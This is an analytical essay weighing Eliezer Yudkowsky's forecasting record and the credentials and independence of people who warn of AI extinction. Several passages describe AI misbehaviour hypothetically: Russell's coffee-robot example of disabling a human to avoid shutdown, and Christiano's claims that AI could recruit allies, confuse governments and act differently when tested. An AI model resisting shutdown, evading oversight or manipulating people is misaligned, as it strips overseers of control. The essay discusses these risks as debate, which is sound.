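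The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that you can describe any behaviour as maximising some score, if the score is complicated enough. The theorems therefore don't show by themselves that an AI will pursue goals in a dangerous way. But Shah commented under Garfinkel's post that his objection defeats only one version of the argument. People will build AIs to get things done, which is a separate reason to expect them to have goals. Garfinkel later said he would add caveats to this example or drop it.

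Garfinkel's last complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, pointed to a 20,000-word series of essays with titles such as "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly". Garfinkel knew of this writing but thought it explained why Yudkowsky was slow to worry about AI, not why his predicted dates were wrong.

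Yudkowsky has also made fun of his own dates. He once wrote of "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had called 2020 the most realistic estimate for when a self-improving AI would take off, and had expected "nanowar, before 2015". Habryka reads this as a plain admission that Yudkowsky was wrong and would not reason the same way today. The passage shows that Yudkowsky knows about the errors, but Garfinkel had asked for an account of how they had changed his later forecasts.

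### Is it fair to use a young man's mistakes?

Habryka compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's old school essay. He wrote that as a schoolboy he had believed any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year, and that he was confident he could find worse examples from the youth of every effective altruism leader.

Garfinkel answered that few people with silly teenage opinions start an organisation to act on them and spend years working for it. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's old belief closely resembles his present one, because in both a new technology is about to kill everyone. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky deserved credit for acting on an unusual belief, and that a teenager who held one and did nothing about it would be worse. That may be a good defence of his character, but it doesn't make his forecast any better.

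The resemblance does make the nanotechnology mistake more informative than a random youthful blunder. But Garfinkel cites only two forecasts that clearly failed, and Yudkowsky made them within about two years of each other, more than two decades ago. Garfinkel defended using such old forecasts by arguing that predictions about world-changing technology take a long time to fail unambiguously. He is right, but this also means that the clearest evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement is the most out of date.

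After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that readers could fairly call his central thesis "importantly under-supported". He had shown that Yudkowsky made some bad predictions. But Yudkowsky had also developed many of the first arguments about AI risk and had probably thought about it for longer than anyone, and Garfinkel had done little to weigh this against the predictions.

Garfinkel also regretted not explaining how he chose the examples. Years earlier he had read old papers and mailing lists and got the impression that some dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. He wasn't sure he could defend that claim, so he left it out and used the examples that first came to mind. Habryka noted that the only two strong examples came from the same stage. Garfinkel still maintained that the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and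 overconfident predictions.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". A cautious researcher who never says anything bold has no failures to count, so a listener who simply counts failures will end up trusting people who have said nothing useful. Ngo also suspected that Yudkowsky reports the conclusions of his own reasoning, while other people first adjust their numbers towards what everyone else thinks. Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then take the general direction of his views very seriously.

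Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker, but thought this was a poor reason to adopt his probability estimates. He wrote that the first person to take seriously the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. People who pioneer a theory may be attached to it, and they may have been early because they were too confident before the evidence was in.

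Shah explained why the exact number can matter. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at something like 99.99%. At that figure, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity is worth doing in only one possible future out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. At 50%, it is worth doing in half of them. Others in the discussion guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%. Even then, a funder who adopted the number would cut the value they place on preventing such a pandemic to a twentieth, while one who adopted only Yudkowsky's ideas might decide to fund some AI safety research too.

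### Torres's list of dates

Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, cited some of the same failures in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, an October 2025 Truthdig review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The review opens with three failed predictions.

| What Torres reports | What Yudkowsky wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The singularity would come in 2021, soon changed to 2025 | Torres quotes no words of his for these dates | It came in neither year |
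| Nanotechnology would suddenly emerge and kill everyone by 2010 | Nanotechnology "no later than 2010"; "nanowar, before 2015" | Neither arrived |
| His team would build superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010" | The same words, after a range of 2005 to 2020, and "only a guess" | The team did not build one |

Torres is right that these forecasts failed but makes them sound a little worse than they were. Yudkowsky gave 2010 as a date for nanotechnology, not for everybody's death. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky wrote most of that essay at 17, and his guess was only a few years ahead of Eric Drexler's, the main authority on the subject. Bensinger admits that the guess was still wrong, even though it followed an expert's. The forecast for superintelligence gave a wider range of dates, but it failed too, because 2020 has passed.

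Torres also writes that Yudkowsky half-jokingly told people in 2022 to accept their fate, which is nearly the opposite of what he announced. In a passage that Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky answers "Don't be ridiculous" to an imagined reader who asks whether dying with dignity means accepting certain death and giving up the fight.

The main charge in Torres's Truthdig review concerns Yudkowsky and Soares's goals rather than the failed dates. Torres accuses them of hiding that they want to build superintelligence eventually and let posthuman beings inherit the universe. There is good evidence that they want superintelligence built eventually. MIRI said in a 2024 report that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems, but that this should wait until people knew how to do so safely. Yudkowsky has also said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only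 reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, though he insists that nobody faces this choice.

A reader may well want to know this before trusting him about what sort of future to aim for, but it doesn't count against his warning. Torres agrees that a superintelligence nobody could control "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default", but doubts that anyone is close to building one. Torres wants a permanent ban anyway.

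### Mistakes that no date can settle

Some critics also count Yudkowsky's opinions on science and philosophy as part of his record. An August 2023 post called him "frequently, confidently, egregiously wrong". One of its technical examples was his view that the human brain is nowhere near the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. This matters to AI because if brains were already near the limit, computers could not think much more efficiently than people.

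Yudkowsky replied that his critic had named no actual mistake and had only reported that somebody who claimed a lot of authority thought he was wrong. He then gave a reason that a physicist could check, unlike the appeal to authority. Each time a synapse fires, the brain has to pump thousands of ions and other molecules back to where they started. Each movement uses energy that the brain can't recover, and he could not believe that an efficient computation would need them all.

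Commenters on Garfinkel's post had a similar argument about quantum mechanics. Yudkowsky has said that the many-worlds interpretation, in which roughly every possible outcome of a measurement really happens, is obviously correct. A former professional physicist agreed with him completely. Paul Christiano agreed with most of what Yudkowsky had said, but thought he was wrong to compare this with our certainty that the Earth goes round the Sun, which would survive even if physicists had misunderstood quantum mechanics. Christiano also said that this wasn't really a matter of track record, because nothing had happened since to show who was right. A reader would have to know already how confident Yudkowsky should have been for such cases to suggest that he is overconfident.

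### What he got right

Yudkowsky's greatest success was taking the danger of AI seriously when hardly anyone else did. Gwern recalls that even on a mailing list for the most alarmed people of the time, many members expected any clever machine to turn out friendly by itself. One commenter compared Yudkowsky to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb years before his colleagues but wrongly expected the Nazis to win the war.

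This success is harder to score than it looks, because many researchers coming to share some of his worry is not the same as the event he predicted happening. Garfinkel imagines someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, though not to anywhere near 50%. That person had noticed something real but could still have been badly overconfident.

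Yudkowsky failed to predict the success of deep learning, and Bensinger rates him below Shane Legg and Dario Amodei for this. He also expected computers to take longer to master the board game Go than another researcher, Carl Shulman, expected. So he has not always overestimated how fast AI would progress.

Yudkowsky's best result on a question with numbers and a deadline comes from an exchange with Christiano. They discussed whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%.

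In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google DeepMind system had reached that standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad's president confirmed a score of 35 out of 42, according to TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad*. Willison (2025) noted that an OpenAI system got the same score by solving the same five of the six problems. Only about 8% of the human contestants win gold.

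Yudkowsky and Christiano had not quite agreed on terms. The public challenge they were discussing required the AI's makers to release it openly before the contest, a condition Yudkowsky set aside as a foolish obstacle. He was estimating the chance that an AI would have the ability by the end of 2025. Christiano said on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had meant an AI built before the contest. He first put the chance below 4%, then raised it after looking at the actual problems and the scores needed for a medal. Two systems reached gold in July, so the result favours Yudkowsky on either deadline.

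But it favours him only modestly. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Yudkowsky's 16% gives (1 − 0.16)², or about 0.71, and Christiano's 8% gives about 0.85. Each man gave only a bound, so Yudkowsky's true score may be better and Christiano's worse. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

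Christiano had offered one "bit" of credit if Yudkowsky won, which means doubling the odds that Yudkowsky is the better guide. A listener who had trusted them equally on the speed of AI progress should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. This is some evidence, but a single question can't show much about anyone.

### How the critics have done

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a 2022 post by the LessWrong user Jotto, compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps saying that trouble is coming and takes credit after every fall in the market. Jotto argues that forecasters earn prestige only if they make their forecasts in advance, word them so that people can agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck.

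Yudkowsky's Olympiad forecast meets most of these conditions, but he has made few like it. He has called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and said he avoids turning his intuitions about timing into probabilities. That makes it hard to show that he was wrong or credit him for being right. Garfinkel's six examples don't meet Jotto's conditions, because Garfinkel picked them afterwards and most had no number attached.

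Yudkowsky's opponents have made mistakes too. In the 2008 debate, Hanson praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and it now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel thinks Hanson was still closer to the truth about computing power and data. Christiano thinks Hanson did better on how gradual and widely shared progress would be, but badly on how soon it would come. Gwern, Bensinger and Yudkowsky himself think Yudkowsky did better overall. Since well-informed people still disagree about who won after years of evidence, the two men probably should have put more numbers in their debate.

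Some forecasters with excellent records on other questions also did badly on the Olympiad question. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, these "superforecasters" gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold by 2025. The experts who took part gave it about 9%.

This is only one question, but it is a reason for caution about relying on track records. The superforecasters had some of the best track records in the world and still did worse here than either Yudkowsky or Christiano.

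Many sceptics have made no predictions specific enough to score. LeCun's remark about professional scaremongers contains no date or probability, and neither does Torres's statement that superintelligence is nowhere near. Critics could at least check Yudkowsky's embarrassing guesses about 2010. A sceptic who is confident that superintelligence is a long way off could name a year and say how sure they are that it won't arrive before then.

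### What a record cannot settle

Unlike a golden hat, a person's old forecasts are evidence of how he reasons about this sort of question. Someone who was too sure in 1999 and again in 2001 that technology was about to transform the world may be too sure now. For a listener judging the 99.5% figure, that record is more useful than knowing that he has no degree. It is a good reason to lower the figure, although two old cases are too few to show by how much.

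One commenter under Garfinkel's post questioned whether the nanotechnology scare should count against Yudkowsky at all, because if he had been right about extinction, nobody would be alive to give him credit.

Another commenter replied with a story. Terrorists have tied you up with your friend Eli, who is 99% sure that a device across the room is a bomb, with a 50% chance of going off each minute. Twelve hours later you are both alive, and Eli says he thinks there is a bomb in the light fixture as well. You would not believe him, with good reason. A real bomb would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of not going off in the first ten minutes, so ten quiet minutes are enough to lower the probability that the device is a bomb from 99% to about 9%. The first commenter conceded but still felt it was unfair that a person who predicts the end of the world can never collect on a bet.

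The same calculation doesn't work for AI doom. Eli's bomb could have gone off at any minute, so every minute without an explosion counted against him. Yudkowsky expects the disaster only after somebody builds a superintelligence, so safe years before then are roughly what he would predict. Nobody could score his main forecast until it was too late to use the result.

Most of Yudkowsky's shorter-term forecasts concern how capable AI will become, so they can't test his prediction that it will kill us. An engineer who expected superintelligence to arrive soon and be perfectly friendly could also have put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold above 16%. The medal is therefore evidence about the speed of AI progress, but almost none about whether AI will kill us. To get that evidence, Yudkowsky and critics such as Barnett and colleagues would have to publish conflicting numerical forecasts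 of how AI systems will behave before the systems are tested. They could forecast, for example, how often the next generation of models will deceive the people testing them.

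## Are AI doom messengers with strong credentials attacked less?

If critics' real objection to Yudkowsky were his lack of a degree, they should have no reason to attack Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell personally, since all three are eminent computer scientists who warn that AI could end humanity. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for his work on neural networks.

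Comparing attacks on messengers with and without strong credentials is only a rough test, because one critic may care about degrees while another distrusts anyone who has worked for an AI company. To show that the objection about degrees is a pretext, you would need to find the same critic dismissing Yudkowsky for lacking a degree and Hinton for some other personal reason.

### Replies to Hinton, Bengio and Russell

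In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning group, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, open-source AI. Hinton answered on Twitter that Ng's theory did not fit his own decision to leave Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. LeCun then replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by having open research banned.

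Ng questioned the motives of companies, but that can't explain why Hinton, who had just left one, would say the same thing. LeCun accepted that Hinton and Bengio were sincere when he used the word "inadvertently", and criticised the effect of their warnings. LeCun had an interest of his own, since he worked for Meta, which was giving its models away.

Critics also bring up Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. Hospitals still employ many radiologists, and Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly. This is a fair criticism of his forecasting, like the one Garfinkel made of Yudkowsky's.

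Other critics have responded to the argument itself. In a public exchange on Facebook in October 2019, LeCun argued that machines would have no urge to dominate people unless somebody built one in. Russell answered with a toy problem. A robot earns a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and nothing for anything else. A person nearby has some small probability p of switching it off first, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. The robot's average reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button, however small p is, and the robot needs no instinct for survival or power to choose it.

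LeCun replied that designers would add safeguards to the robot's goal. The two men disagree about how hard it is to write down everything a machine must not do, and they argued the point without discussing each other's character. Bengio was treated similarly in June 2023, when he and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI is an existential threat. The audience moved slightly towards the sceptics, though most still sided with Bengio.

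LeCun has generally been rude about people who warn of AI doom, but when he faced people as qualified as he is, he mostly argued about AI rather than about them.

### The Toronto lectures

In November 2026 Hinton hosted three evenings of lectures in Toronto by Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano had given AI a lower chance of Olympiad gold than Yudkowsky did. He opened the lectures by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

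Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member's figure was for the next year alone, and that he thought AI companies should stop their work on better algorithms "right now". The board member used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

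Christiano also explained why people might fail to stop such a system. He said that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against each other, Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. If a government tried to shut it down, he said, an ordinary person might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing its power. He added that AI systems can already tell when somebody is testing them and adjust their behaviour. Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control, Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*.

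Journalists introduced Christiano by his qualifications, as an "OpenAI board member" in Constantin's headline, an "expert" in Gibbs's and "a top AI researcher" in Wells's. Marantz, by contrast, wrote of a "bearded guy with a fedora". Wells, a Canadian political journalist, began his account with "It's hard to believe I'm writing this" and said the lectures had made the danger feel more real. Christiano's credentials affected how reporters presented a claim that would have sounded wild from a stranger.

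News reports are not the same as replies from opponents, though, and the lectures took place less than a month ago. Both sides could also use Christiano's seat on the board against him. A sceptic could say that he is advertising OpenAI's technology by making it sound powerful, but would have to explain why an advertiser wants the company to stop improving its product. Someone who fears AI could ask why he joined.

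### Jacob Coxon

Coxon had less standing than any of these men, but more direct experience of the latest models than most people who comment on them. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI, and said both companies were "gambling with our lives".

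In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views for the announcement, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Leike had helped lead OpenAI's alignment work, so seniority does not determine whose warning spreads.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a careful account of what Coxon said. He said the companies' safety work could not keep up with the pressure to compete, though he didn't call it fake. He also said that researchers see the danger but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

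Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He gave his own estimate of the chance of extinction and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

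Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, disagreed, saying that the groundwork for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" had been laid long before and that Coxon's posts were "just the match that lit the fire". A psy op, or psychological operation, is a campaign to manipulate what people think. Musk was replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher whose case Ough (2026) sets out in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*. Thayer found that people who already feared extinction had spread the posts within minutes. He pointed out that the networks funding such people overlap with AI companies' investors, since Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both fund AI safety and have invested in Anthropic. He also thought it suspicious that the warning came so close to Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence.

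Thayer's facts are weak evidence of a plot, because people who fear extinction would share a post like Coxon's at once even if nobody had organised it. Thayer's theory also makes little financial sense, since the aim he describes, to "regulate AI into oblivion", would ruin Anthropic's investors. Ough describes a more coherent version, in which the leading companies want regulation so expensive that no small rival can afford it.

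By 10 September The Washington Post was reporting that Coxon had become a target on the right. *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026) and *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026) raised doubts on conservative websites the same day. Most members of Congress who had demanded action were Democrats, which helps explain why the argument about him became partisan so quickly.

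Coxon's finances count against the theory that he was promoting Anthropic. He told Axios that he left before any of his shares in the company vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that employees must stay six months for their shares to vest and that Coxon left after four, so he could have kept the shares by waiting two more months to give the same warning. He still has equity in OpenAI, but he attacked OpenAI too. He also probably wasn't trying to cause a sensation, since he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors and that his worry was about the future.

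Two weeks later, the media company Pirate Wires made a more serious charge. It said that Coxon had denied working with any outside organisation, but that a public relations firm called DEY., which represents many prominent AI safety figures, had been booking his interviews. The statement relies on unnamed sources, one of whom said the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews timed to coincide with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the statement on a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, and Smith (2026) covered it in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*.

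Getting help with interviews after more than a hundred million views is not sinister. Interviews booked beforehand would suggest that some campaigners knew what was coming. If Coxon had help and denied it, he misled people, and they can fairly trust him less on anything for which he is the only witness.

Coxon's main claim is that AI's own builders sincerely fear it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and he is not the only witness to this. Hubinger, one of his colleagues, has confirmed that he shares the fear, and that remains true whatever anyone discovers about a publicist. Whether the fear is correct is a separate question. Coxon's sacrifice doesn't answer it, since people also give up money for false beliefs.

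Other critics questioned Coxon's competence, much as they question Yudkowsky's. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had been in the job for four months and had worked in the industry for three years. *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) calls the claim of extinction "absolutely preposterous" and says that Coxon was "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory", before turning to his statements.

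Insider experience did not protect Coxon from attack, but it changed the usual accusation from ignorance to bad faith. In the experiments on scientists, accusations of bad faith did more damage.

Some critics disagreed without attacking anyone's credentials or personal presentation. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that the researcher had not told the public what to do about the danger. Security experts told Hall (2026), for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic.

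Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, did a bit of both. He began by noting that the latest alarm had arrived just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Then he analysed the risk with a standard formula:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the thing that might do harm, the exposure is what it could harm, and the vulnerability is how badly the hazard would affect it. For extinction, the exposure is every human life from some point in the next decade until the sun burns out. That is so large that multiplying the three factors can give a frightening result even if the other two are guesses. Benthall objects that "AI" is too vague to serve as the hazard, and that far more likely harms are more mundane. The strength of this objection doesn't depend on whether AI companies have raised money from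 investors.

### Attacks on the community

Credentials protect people less against the charge of belonging to a strange group. Duncan argues that to judge Coxon's warning, people need to understand the internet subculture that the loudest warnings come from. He writes that its alumni work in AI companies, safety institutes and the philanthropic organisations that decide what counts as AI safety. He describes a ceremony in December 2025 where nearly 500 people, including employees of organisations that build AI or try to contain it, gathered in a Berkeley music hall to sing and reflect on the possible end of humanity.

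His essay also collects allegations of coercion and violence. These allegations may be good reasons to avoid the people involved, but they are not evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

Gyges goes further and calls everyone else in AI safety "in effect, a smokescreen" for a core group around Yudkowsky. If you accept this, no credential can count in favour of a warning, because even a Nobel Prize would only make the cover more convincing. Gyges offers no way to tell a researcher who is covering for Yudkowsky from one who has looked at the same question and become worried.

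Gyges has better evidence for the narrower claim that Yudkowsky has influenced people who play down his influence. Gyges cites Altman's tribute and a January 2015 conference on AI in Puerto Rico that both Yudkowsky and Musk attended. Musk co-founded OpenAI that December.

But the people Yudkowsky has influenced don't all do what he wants. Altman has praised him, yet runs a company that Yudkowsky wants to shut down. If such people had merely absorbed his opinions, they would not be building the technology he says will kill them.

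The essay quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon and whom Gyges describes as very senior. On 13 September someone asked him why people in the industry so rarely engage with Yudkowsky and Soares. He replied that they "aren't taken very seriously for various reasons", mocked the group's private life, and said that Soares had looked at home among the "crazies" on Tucker Carlson's show.

He then called Yudkowsky a good man and one of the most powerful philosophers of the century. He wrote, "When he says something I take it quite seriously", and added that he has to "psychologically tamp down my immune reaction".

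Gyges finds this pair of opinions extremely common. They are compatible, because you can think that a man has awful friends and good ideas. The reaction roon describes is close to what the Floridian on LessWrong feared, that people would be put off before they had considered the argument. Unlike most of Tucker Carlson's viewers, roon knows the work well enough to overcome that feeling.

Critics can challenge the same circle without attacking anyone's credentials or personal presentation. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker does so in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a long essay about the blogger Scott Alexander that criticizes the forecasts. He quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in 2025, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. He also cites Alexander's estimates that AI has between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of wiping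 out humanity.

Pinker jokes about the year in the title, which was about six weeks away when he wrote, but he reports fairly that 2027 was only the forecasters' most likely single year for the event. Their median, the date by which they thought it had a 50% chance of happening, was somewhat later. If it doesn't happen in 2027, that will count against them less than a reader of the title might expect.

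Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate for money. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. Yudkowsky's $10,000 debate supports his point.

### How independent are the warnings?

A reasonable concern behind the insults is that if the people who warn of extinction share a forum, funders, employers and friends, a listener may be hearing one opinion repeated rather than several independent ones.

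After Coxon resigned, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) listed nine experts who say that AI could kill everyone. In the earlier worked example, one expert's word raised a listener's probability from 10% to 31%. Nine fully independent experts of that quality would raise it above 99.99%, but if eight had copied the ninth, it would stay at 31%. Real experts are partly independent, and nobody has measured how much. Zeteo also picked only people who were worried.

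The critics have some support from within academia. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard. She compares outsiders' suspicion to how you feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". The article also reports that the subject is now very popular in ordinary computer science departments, which should bring in people with no tie to the old community. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors in alignment, have risen about twentyfold in three years. That growth is harder to interpret, because mentors can pass on their opinions as well as their skills.

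It isn't clear that money influences researchers in the direction Thayer assumes. Some people who fear extinction complain that the big funders are too gentle with Anthropic because of their ties to the company. A researcher who depends on such a funder might have a reason to play up the danger in general but also to play down Anthropic's part in it.

The usual answer to these attacks is that the worry is older than the community and has reached people outside it. In 1965, 14 years before Yudkowsky was born, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control. The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, from 1995, has a section on what might happen if AI research succeeds.

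Hinton worked on neural networks for decades before he warned of AI doom. In 2023 he said that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One of his reasons, which came from his own field rather than from LessWrong, was that many copies of the same digital model can learn different things and share them almost instantly, while people have to teach each other slowly. Bengio also changed his mind in 2023, after ChatGPT came out.

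This reply works better for some of them than for others. It works well for Hinton, at least on how fast AI is improving. His agreement adds less on why a capable AI would seek power, because he gives much the same reasons as Yudkowsky and Russell. Russell runs a research centre at Berkeley that has received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the funders on Thayer's list. He had been writing about the problem for two decades by the time of the grant, so the money almost certainly did not give him the idea.

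Christiano is plainly an insider who wrote a paper with Yudkowsky in 2014, but he has also argued with him in public for years. Goldman's test is whether one person would have disagreed if the other were wrong, and Christiano has shown many times that he is willing to. His warning that the risk over the next three years is high is therefore stronger evidence than the same warning from someone who has always agreed with Yudkowsky. Hubinger and Coxon were colleagues, so they may share a mood as well as a view. But both have seen Anthropic's models from the inside, which gives them evidence that fans of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story don't get from reading it.

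### Defenders who cite the Nobel Prize

Defenders of the warnings are not always consistent about credentials. When critics mention Yudkowsky's schooling, defenders answer, like the reviewer in The Argument, that only the truth of the claim matters. Yet in *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, the AI Safety Foundation advertises the host as a "Nobel laureate", and Zeteo's headline uses the number of experts as an argument. Even Yudkowsky, who thinks rational people should care about ideas and not personalities, listed Bengio among his book's admirers in a post marking its anniversary.

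Different people said most of these things, and members of a movement can disagree. There is also one way to cite Hinton that is consistent with ignoring degrees. If a critic says that only people who don't understand neural networks fear AI, a defender can refute that by naming Hinton as a counterexample, without claiming that his prize makes him right.

Credentials do matter if the defender wants a listener to believe in the danger because a Nobel laureate does. That can be reasonable for a listener who can't check the argument, but that listener must then give Yudkowsky's word less weight than Hinton's. Anyone who counts Hinton's and Bengio's Turing Award in favor of the warning also has to count LeCun's against it.
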